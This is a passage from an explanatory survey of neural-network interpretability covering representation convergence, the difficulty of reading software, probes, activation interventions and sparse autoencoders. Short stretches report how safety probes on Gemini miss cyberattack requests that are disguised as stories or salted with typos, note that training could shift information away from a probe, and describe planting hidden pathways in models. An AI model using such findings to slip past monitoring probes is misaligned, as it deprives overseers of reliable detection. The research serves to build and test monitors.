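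The dispute has continued through 2026. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) find that the correction can remove the overall trend when researchers apply it to the best score over many layers, so they consider convergence of the overall arrangement an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On a common similarity score with a maximum of 1, untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612, so much of the similarity must come from the models' shared design. Among the trained models, agreement was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

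*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that the Platonic hypothesis cannot be true or false until its supporters specify which differences between codes to ignore. Two codes can match almost automatically on a small sample if any linear transformation between them is ignored, but models with different widths and training goals will generally not match if distances must be identical.

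Even if the distances between all texts were exactly the same in two networks, those distances would not give a reader a list of parts. Rotating a representation leaves every distance unchanged, so the two networks could still have no neuron in common. This may partly explain why the five GPT-2 models shared so few. Matching distances would make it easier to reuse a description of one network for another, once someone had found the transformation between them. But the description might still not use human concepts, because networks that learn from similar data could all share a concept that people have never needed.

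## Why large software systems are also hard to read

The parts of a trained network have no names, and there may be no single correct way to divide it into parts. People divide ordinary software into named parts as they write it, yet large programs are also hard to understand. Some of the difficulty of reading a network may therefore come from how much it does, and would remain even if people had written it by hand.

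### Complexity without a picture

In the essay *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of software into accidental ones, which come from tools such as a clumsy programming language, and essential ones, which come from the design itself. The design is a structure of interlocking data and algorithms that is the same in any notation. If accidental difficulties take up a share *a* of the work, perfect tools that eliminated these difficulties would multiply productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). A tenfold gain would require *a* to be at least 0.9, and Brooks believed that the essential difficulties were the hard part of building software.

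Programmers who notice two similar pieces of source code merge them into one, so a larger program mostly contains more distinct parts rather than more copies of the same ones. Many details are arbitrary because a program has to fit rules and other systems that different people designed for their own reasons. Successful programs also keep changing, because users think of new uses for them and because they stay in use longer than the machines they first ran on.

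Brooks added that software has no natural picture like a building's floor plan. Suppose an online shop has a checkout function that reads prices from a table, and a separate job that updates the table every night. A diagram of function calls shows no link between the two. A data-flow diagram links them, but a reader needs a third diagram, showing the order of events, to see that the job has to finish before the shop opens.

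A network's neurons all perform the same few operations, and a diagram of its layers can fit on a page. But the diagram is the same before training, when the network can do nothing useful. Everything the network has learned is in its weights. Brooks warned that a description that omits a program's complexity often omits its essence, and the same may be true of the weights. If a network has learned millions of separate facts and exceptions, a complete account of it would be very long even if every feature had a name.

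### Knowledge that stays with the programmers

Even complete source code may lack something a reader needs. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called a theory. Programmers have this theory if they can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify its design, and see how best to fit in a change. Naur thought that nobody could write all of this knowledge down. Changing a program well depends on noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and he held that no list of criteria can capture such resemblances, just as none can capture the resemblance between two faces.

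His main evidence concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Group A wrote it, and group B then extended it to handle a larger programming language. Group B had the source code, full documentation and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several of its major proposals, group B ignored facilities described at length in the documentation and relied on patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simple structure. Members of group A spotted these problems immediately and found simple solutions within the existing design.

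Other programmers later took over the compiler without help from group A. About ten years on, its original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective. In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, though it may keep running. He called it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documentation alone, and thought a new team would usually do better to write a new program.

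The compiler's history supports a weaker claim. The later programmers understood it well enough to keep modifying it, though a member of group A, which had written it, judged that they did so badly. Naur had no similar program to compare it with whose original programmers had stayed. *Measuring Program Comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018) reports a related account from two engineers who had led the rebuilding of old systems. They said that such systems have little or no documentation, so developers first read the source code and write the documentation themselves, and that understanding the code takes more than 90 per cent of their time. People can therefore regain some understanding, but it takes a lot of time. Naur expected this understanding to differ from the original theory, and the engineers' account doesn't show whether it did.

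A trained network has no equivalent of group A, because its engineers can explain and justify the training procedure, but nobody has ever had the theory of its weights.

### A function without its names

Compilation can remove the names that programmers chose. This function, in the programming language C, might belong to the online shop:

```
// Loyalty discount agreed with the sales team
unsigned member_price(unsigned cents, unsigned years) {
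    if (years >= 5)
        return cents - cents / 10;
    return cents;
}
```

A function might give a 10 per cent discount to customers who have been members for at least five years. A compiler could turn this function into instructions for a common type of processor. Developers often also strip the finished program, deleting the table of names, or symbols, that would otherwise accompany it.

```
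      mov   eax, edi
      cmp   esi, 4
      jbe   L1
      mov   edx, edi
      mov   ecx, 3435973837
      imul  rdx, rcx
      shr   rdx, 35
      sub   eax, edx
L1:   ret
```

Short codes such as "edi" are storage slots in the processor, and L1 marks an address. The processor copies the first input, compares the second with 4, and skips to the end if the second is 4 or less. Otherwise it multiplies the first input by 3,435,973,837 and shifts the result 35 binary places to the right, which divides it by 2^35. The constant is 2^35/10, rounded up, so the two steps divide the input by 10 and drop the remainder. For 2,000 cents and six years, they give 200, and the function returns 1,800.

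A reverse engineer who recognises this trick can recover the whole calculation:

f(a, b) = a − a/10 if b is greater than 4, and otherwise a

This formula, with the division rounded down, predicts the output for every input. But nothing in it refers to cents, years or members, and the same instructions could slow a pump by a tenth when more than four alarms are active. The surrounding program may help, because stripping doesn't remove text that the program displays. The words "Your member price" nearby would be a strong clue. The agreement with the sales team appeared only in the comment, so nobody could recover it by studying the instructions.

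A network is harder to read than compiled code. In compiled code, the instruction "sub" always subtracts, and the reverse engineer can look up the standard technique that produces the odd constant. No manual explains the value of a weight, which results from many thousands of small adjustments. The reverse engineer is also looking for names that once existed. The programmer had some purpose in mind, which limits the plausible guesses to things that people do, and a copy of the source code would show which guess is right. Nobody ever named the features of a network, so researchers can test a proposed label only by studying the network and its inputs.

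### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that limits automatic program analysis. It covers any property of what a program computes, rather than how its source code looks, that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program returns 1,800 for the inputs 2,000 and 6. To find out whether another program, P, ever stops, someone could build a program that runs P, ignores its result, and then computes the member price. This new program returns 1,800 for those inputs only if P stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

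The theorem concerns a single method for all programs, so people can still prove things about a particular program. For instance, the function above never returns more than the original price, because it returns either that price or that price minus a number that is at least zero. Automatic tools can also give correct answers for many programs if they are allowed to return "unknown" for others.

Rice's theorem does not explain why networks are hard to read. One pass through a language model takes a fixed number of steps, and its input has a maximum length, so in principle someone could test every input. This is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of only ten tokens. Even a complete list of the outputs would not identify the internal representations that produced them, as the two skull networks show.

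### How developers spend their time

Xia and colleagues measured how much work goes into understanding existing software. They recorded 78 professional developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies for two weeks, a total of 3,148 working hours. The recording tool followed keyboard and mouse activity in programming tools, web browsers and document editors, and sorted the time into four categories:

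| Activity | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Comprehension, such as reading source code or documentation | 58% |
| Navigation, such as searching and following links | 24% |
| Editing source code | 5% |
| Other | 13% |

The tool had to infer comprehension from signs such as small mouse movements, but its totals were within a quarter of a percentage point of the totals from two developers who labelled their own time. Earlier studies, which were smaller and used mostly students, gave figures of 35 and 70 per cent. In the new study, senior developers spent a smaller share of their time on comprehension than junior ones, and projects with released software required more comprehension than those still in development.

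The researchers also looked at 200 sessions in which comprehension took more than 20 minutes, and found missing or inadequate comments in 92 and meaningless names in 75. One method had five file readers called "br1" to "br5", and developers kept going back to check which was which. Without a matching sample of short sessions, these counts show which problems are common in slow sessions but not how much time each one adds.

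*Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study* (2026) reports that the length of a method correlates strongly with earlier measures of comprehension and may have distorted their results. Comments tend to occur in large, complex code that is hard to read, so a comment can indicate difficulty as well as reduce it. Most research on code comprehension uses short pieces of code, but Levy and Feitelson argue in *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems* that understanding a whole system is a different activity.

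### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) examined whether complete access to a system can make up for missing names and documents. They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, accurately enough for a simulation to run old video games. Engineers know how such a processor works: it fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves data between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. Jonas and Kording tested whether standard methods from neuroscience would lead to that description.

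They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal. In one of several tests, they imitated brain lesions by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Forcing any one of 1,565 transistors on made no difference, while for 1,560 others all three games failed. Another 186 transistors each stopped exactly one game. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as steps in an addition, and none is specific to a game, but a researcher could easily have concluded from these results that some were "Donkey Kong transistors".

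Other methods also gave misleading or incomplete results. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording give as examples had no direct role in setting that brightness. A method for finding patterns across all the transistors picked out the clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory, which are real parts of the design but explain little about how the chip computes. A statistical test of influence between regions correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

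Jonas and Kording suggest several reasons why the methods didn't reveal the chip's design. Each game involves many operations at once, so the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single calculation. Jonas and Kording also looked for patterns without a theory of what to find, whereas someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. And they didn't look for a hierarchy, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of the arithmetic unit.

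Researchers can make the same mistakes with networks. Brightness could be decoded from transistors that had no direct role in producing it. The lesions identified transistors that the chip used, but a part can be necessary for a behaviour without representing it. The comparison has limits, since Jonas and Kording simulated only ten seconds of each game, and researchers who study networks can choose simpler inputs and make more precise changes. But Jonas and Kording could check their results against a known design. They recommend testing methods on systems whose design is known before relying on those methods elsewhere.

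### Systems that mix source code and learned parts

Programmers divide a system into modules so that they can change one without reading the rest. Learned components weaken the boundaries between modules. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) draw on experience at Google to explain that if the typical values of one input to a model change, retraining may change the weights on all the others. They sum this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and call the problem entanglement.

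Improving one part of a system can cause errors in another. Suppose a thermometer reads two degrees too high, and a model that predicts electricity demand has learned to correct for it. When an engineer repairs the thermometer, the model keeps making the correction, so its predictions get worse. Someone could read all the source code for both the thermometer and the model without finding a mistake. Compilers can trace which pieces of source code depend on each other, but Sculley and colleagues found that tools for tracing data dependencies were much rarer. Other teams may also start using a model's output without telling its owners, who then cannot know what a change will break.

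The numbers that pass between components often lack labels as well. A plain number might be a probability or a decision threshold, and Sculley and colleagues recommend storing that information with it. The engineers who set up the system can do this because they know what the number means, but they could not do it for most of the activations inside the model.

### Source code that AI systems write

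Naur assumed that programmers build up their theory of a program by working on it. A developer who asks an AI system for source code in ordinary language may skip much of that work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. Pull requests are proposed changes to source code, which colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI.

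| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so reviewers had more to read in each one. Human review declined across the company, not only for AI-written changes. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to receive a human review. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the measure would miss code that works today but that nobody will be able to modify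 next year.

These figures measure reviewing, and a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment. In the main estimate by He and colleagues, AI raised each developer's output by 46 per cent. If the developers had divided their time like those in the study by Xia and colleagues, eliminating all editing would have raised output by only about 5 per cent. In that case, the tools must also have shortened the reading and searching, or developers must have submitted changes that they understood less thoroughly. The gain was also much smaller in repositories from before 2022. This would fit Naur's view that old programs depend on unwritten knowledge, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

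More direct evidence is mixed. He and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. Martin-Lopez and colleagues found that AI assistance weakened developers' understanding of their source code. Borg and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which developers took over source code that others had written with AI help, and found no sign that it was harder to maintain. Both results could be right, because source code can be clear to a newcomer even if the person who submitted it never studied it closely. Naur's definition suggests the stricter test of asking the people responsible for a program to justify its parts and plan a change that fits the design.

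### Causes compared

Large programs and trained networks both contain more detail than one person can keep in mind, and better labels would not fix that. They differ most in where a reader can look for missing information. The names of a program's parts and the reasons for its design usually existed at some point in source code, documents or someone's memory. Researchers studying a network have to work out what its parts are as well as what they mean.

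| Cause of difficulty | Software that people wrote | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | Many different parts, some of which follow arbitrary rules | A few operations, repeated with up to billions of different weights |
| Missing names | Source code has names, though some are poor; compiling and stripping can remove them | Most internal features never had names |
| Unclear boundaries | Programmers divide the system into functions and modules | Neurons and layers are explicit, but features can cut across them |
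| Missing reasons | The authors know many of them, but may leave | Training explains how the weights arose, but nobody chose them for a purpose |
| Effects of a change | Good modules can contain them | Retraining can change every weight |
| Checking an explanation | Source code, tests and sometimes the authors | Experiments on the network, without an original design for comparison |

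## Testing what a representation contains and what the network uses

Claims about a network's features have to rest on experiments, and some claims need much stronger evidence than others. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim. For the feature "this text is French", they are:

| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder predicts from the activations whether the text is French, and does better than a guess made without them |
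| Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder, such as a linear one, recovers the feature to within a chosen tolerance |
| Identification | The researcher has found the direction in which the network stores the feature |
| Functional substitution | The network behaves the same when it runs on activations rebuilt from a list of features that includes this one |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes the output by the proposed route |
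| Mechanistic faithfulness | An account of how the network uses the feature predicts the results of new experiments |

Evidence for one level is not automatically evidence for another. For example, a decoder can recover a feature even when nobody knows the feature's direction, and reconstructed activations can preserve the output through a different computation.

Researchers have run some of these tests on the French feature. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found single neurons that detect French text in the Pythia family of language models, which makes the feature accessible. They then switched off one such neuron, which, according to Shi and colleagues, raised the prediction error by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. The small model therefore depended on its neuron much more than the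 large one did.

Neither figure shows how the network uses the neuron's activation. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke and Heindrich (2023) traced how a similar neuron, which detects German, affects the model's output. Later neurons recognise short sequences common in German and continue them, but only if the German neuron is active. If this account is right, switching the German neuron on during an English text should trigger German continuations wherever a matching sequence begins. If this worked on sequences that weren't used to develop the account, it would be evidence that the account is mechanistically faithful.

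### Linear probes

Most tests of the two lowest levels use a linear probe. To build one for French, a researcher would:

1. run the network on a few thousand sentences and save the activation vector from one layer for each;
2. label each vector 1 if its sentence is French and 0 if not;
3. fit one weight per activation, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum is high for French and low for everything else, leaving the network itself unchanged;
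4. measure the probe's accuracy on sentences that played no part in the fitting.

Suppose each vector has two numbers and the fitted weights are 2 and −1, with a constant of −1. The activations (1.5, 0.5) then give a score of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the logistic function converts into a probability of 82 per cent that the text is French.

A probe can reach high accuracy even if the network doesn't represent or use the property being tested. The probe may have learned to identify the property on its own. For example, if the vectors recorded only which word was present, a large enough probe could memorise which words are French, and the "French" feature would be in the probe rather than the network. The feature may also be decodable from the network but unused by it. Shi and colleagues note that a linear probe can read many properties of the input even from networks with random weights.

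### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. "Bank" might always have tag 17, whether it is a noun or a verb. The representation cannot contain these arbitrary tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

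Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned meaningless tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because that layer made it easier to tell which word was present.

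*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike natural language, because the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored lowest on selectivity, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

The control also has to account for whatever shortcut the probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect,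 all 50 probes scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

### Amnesic probing

Selectivity does not show whether the network uses what the probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by erasing the property from the activations. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated the process on what remained until a new probe did hardly better than always choosing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to the part of the network that predicts words.

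Removing any directions from a vector can do damage, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The network was BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and it predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
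|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT's final prediction step depends on part of speech. The start of a phrase is easy to decode, but removing that information did not worsen BERT's predictions, perhaps because BERT uses it in earlier layers. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy was unrelated to the damage from removal.

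Their results for grammatical relations are less convincing than the drop to 7.1 per cent suggests. Erasing this property meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones lowered accuracy almost as much. The conclusion about phrases also depends on tests in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing the information that marks the start of a phrase lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.5. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so a property stored in another form could remain.

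### Removing, adding and copying

Amnesic probing is a type of intervention, a method that changes activations during a run and measures the effect on the output. The earlier toy vector for "bank", (0, 3, 1), can illustrate the main types of intervention.

Ablation removes a feature from a representation. The feature "land beside water" has the direction (−1, 1, 1) and a reading of 4. Subtracting 4/3 of that direction leaves (4/3, 5/3, −1/3) and reduces the reading to 0. The "noun" reading is still 3 because the two directions are at right angles. If the directions overlapped, removing one feature would also change the readings of others.

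Researchers who ablate a whole neuron have to choose a replacement value, and zero is not always neutral. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), random replacement values damaged two language models far more than zeros or average values did. The damage therefore depends on the replacement value as well as the neuron.

Steering adds the direction to the original vector. Adding it once gives (−1, 4, 2) and raises the reading from 4 to 7. If the network uses the feature, words such as "muddy" should become more likely. *Legible Failures* (2026) used steering to repair errors in which a model mixes up which items in its prompt belong together. It added a direction based on a probe's reading whenever that reading disagreed with the model's answer, and accuracy rose in all eight models. In the repaired cases, the right answer had been decodable, but the model had not used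 it.

Strong steering can damage a model's other abilities. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison by Wu and colleagues in which every steering method made models worse at following instructions as its strength increased. In earlier layers, stronger steering eventually made even the target concept less evident in the text. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the steering methods.

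Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. A researcher could save the vector at "bank" while the model reads "The river bank was", then substitute it at "bank" while the model reads "The savings bank was". If "muddy" becomes more likely, later layers use something in that vector. Copying only one neuron, or only the part along one direction, narrows down which part they use.

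Patching can also test functional substitution, meaning whether rebuilt activations can replace the original ones. Shi and colleagues report that Makelov and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". For each property of the sentence that earlier work had shown to matter, Makelov and colleagues calculated the average difference between activations with that property and all the others. Rebuilding activations from these differences preserved the behaviour, and editing two of the differences had much the same effect as patching in activations from another sentence. This worked because the task was narrow and its relevant properties were already known.

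### When an intervention misleads

An ablation can have no effect even though the network uses the ablated part. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 for French text and 0 otherwise. A later neuron, B, receives the same signal, F, by another route and computes ReLU(F − A). The next layer reads A + B. On French text, B is normally 0, so the next layer's input of 1 comes from A. If A is set to 0, B becomes 1 and the sum stays the same.

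| Run on French text | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B ablated | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters, because the other would compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. Setting A to 1 during an English text would reveal its role, because the sum would rise from 0 to 1. Self-repair is one possible reason why the French neuron had so little effect in the larger Pythia model, though the model may also have relied less on that neuron in the first place.

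An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose a network's normal activations all lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though both original activations were normal.

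Suppose a later neuron adds the two numbers, subtracts 1.5 and applies a ReLU. Inside the circle the sum never exceeds about 1.41, so this neuron is never active on real inputs. At (1, 1), however, its activation is 0.5. If its output weights favour French words, the patch will produce French, and a researcher will conclude that the first number stores "French" even though the network does not normally use it.

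Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention move activations outside their normal range. This is often harmless, for instance when the change has no effect on later layers. To learn how often it misleads researchers, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026). The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so they could tell which of 1.4 million interventions depended on the pathways.

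Measuring how far a patched vector lay from normal ones was a poor way to spot false successes, and some of these measures did worse than chance on a task about choosing "he" or "she". The risk of false successes was greatest with a method that searches for whichever direction makes the intervention succeed. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100 per cent of this method's successes came mainly from the planted pathways when those pathways involved unusual activity in individual neurons.

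In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent in one test of subject–verb agreement, where the search excluded the directions most likely to hold the real signal. False successes may therefore be rare in ordinary use, but the check can miss unusual combinations of neurons when each neuron is within its usual range.

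### A probe inside a commercial model

A probe used only for detection can rely on information that the network does not use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included short requests and multi-turn conversations, but no very long prompts. To test the probes on long prompts, they hid attack requests in large collections of source code; comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

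| Detector | Short attacks caught | Long-prompt attacks caught | Multi-turn attacks caught | False alarms on ordinary short requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 86.3% | 0.9% | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| Probe with a ten-token window | 91.4% | 97.0% | 73.8% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the request | 91.4% | 93.9% | 86.5% | 0.3% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over every token. If 20 tokens of an attack score +10 each and 900,000 tokens of harmless source code score −1, the average is still about −1. The second probe takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest. Even a linear probe caught 98.3 per cent of the long-prompt attacks when the researchers used the peak of a running average, though it then raised false alarms on 13.6 per cent of harmless long prompts. The activations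 therefore contained the information needed to detect the attacks, even though the first probe failed to do so.

The windowed probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifier, and the work informed probes that Google has since deployed. But the probe caught only 57.5 per cent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 79.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that typos spread through a text also reduced probes' accuracy by about 3.8 percentage points, even when the probes combined information from many tokens. In *Legible Failures*, however, a probe fitted once still predicted errors better than the models' own confidence did when the vocabulary or the surrounding text changed.

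The Gemini results are evidence that a probe can read the information from the model's internal representations, at least for the kinds of request that Kramár and colleagues tested. They do not show that Gemini uses the same information to decide how to answer, or that the probe's direction is one of the model's own features. A good score could also stop being informative if developers trained the model not to trigger the probe. As the blog Astral Codex Ten points out, that training could move the information to a different direction.

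## Splitting activations into learned features

Unlike a probe, which can find only properties that somebody has thought to label, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small second network that researchers train to rebuild the activations of the network they want to read, using a few active units out of a large set. Researchers hope that these units, called latents, will match the original network's features. An SAE only splits the network into parts, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats as the first of three steps in reverse engineering. The other two are describing what each part does and testing those descriptions.

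### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The encoder computes the latents from the activation vector x, and the decoder uses them to rebuild x. Each latent has its own encoder weights and bias, and its own direction in the decoder:

latent = ReLU(encoder weights · x + encoder bias)

rebuilt x = decoder bias + the sum of every latent times its direction

Training lowers a loss with two terms:

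loss = squared distance between x and rebuilt x + λ × the sum of every latent times the length of its direction

The second term makes the SAE use few latents at once, and λ sets the term's weight. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) explains that the term includes the length of each direction because the SAE could otherwise lower the loss by shrinking its latents and lengthening their directions.

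Suppose a layer has two activations and the SAE has three latents, each with a direction of length 1. The encoder weights equal the directions, every encoder bias is −0.2, and the decoder bias is zero. For x = (−3, 4), the latents are:

| Latent | Direction | Weights · x | Latent after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| B | (−0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 4.8 |
| C | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.4 | 0 |

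Only B is active, and the rebuilt vector is 4.8 times B's direction, or (−2.88, 3.84). The squared error is 0.04. If λ is 0.4, the sparsity term is 1.92 and the loss is 1.96. With a bias of zero, B would be 5 and the SAE would rebuild x exactly, but the loss would be 2. The loss is therefore lowest when B is slightly too small to rebuild x exactly. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the sparsity term. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest latents for each input and sets the others to zero.

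Researchers usually have language models describe the latents and score the descriptions, as OpenAI did with neurons. They can also set a latent to a chosen value, pass the rebuilt activations to the rest of the network, and see whether the output changes as the description suggests. This is a separate check, because an SAE of this kind trains only on activations, not on what later layers do with them.

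### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic first tried to build networks that would not need an SAE. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes training models in which very few neurons, in some cases only one, could be active at once. This ruled out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features can give better predictions than one that responds to a single feature. An example is a model with one on/off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the next token is certain when the neuron is on, but three tokens are equally likely when it is off. The average error is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, two tokens are equally likely whether it is on or off, and the average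 error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

Bricken and colleagues then trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. The SAE they studied most closely had 4,096 latents. One of the researchers rated samples of text for 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for the latents, while Cammarata cites a median of 0 for the neurons. The rater's involvement in the project could have biased the scores, but the gap is large, and two automated tests also favoured the latents.

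One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the latent and 98 per cent of those that activated it strongly. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

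Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One latent in the largest SAE responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge.

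Another latent responded to errors in source code. It was active on division by zero and on the misspelling "rihgt" in a program, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers raised its activation while the model read a correct program, the model produced a false error message. When they set the activation far below zero for a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have had without the fault.

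These experiments are strong evidence that some latents correspond to information the model can use. But the researchers chose examples that were easy to interpret, and an artificially large value may have effects that never occur in normal use. Templeton and colleagues also found latents related to deception and the pursuit of power, but they warn against reading much into the existence of these latents. A model needs to represent lying to understand a story about a liar, for example.

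### One feature in several latents

Both papers call the latents "features", which assumes that the SAE has found the network's own units. But the researchers choose the number of latents, and that number affects what each latent represents. In one of the larger SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Researchers call this feature splitting. The model may distinguish all these uses of "the", but the SAE cannot show whether the model represents them as a hundred features or as one feature combined with information about the text's subject.

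A related problem, feature absorption, causes latents that look easy to interpret to stay inactive on some inputs that have the feature. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both features have the value 1 when the input is "short". An SAE that used one latent for each feature would have a sparsity term of 2λ on this input. It could instead use a single latent that points along the sum of the two directions. The sum has length √2, so the term would be only about 1.41λ, and the SAE would still reconstruct the activations exactly.

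The first latent would then respond to "snake" and "silver" but not to "short". Its strongest examples would all fit the label "starts with S", so someone who used it to find such words would miss "short" without any warning. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports gaps of this kind in SAEs trained on real language models and attributes them to sparsity, which favours absorption whenever one feature implies another.

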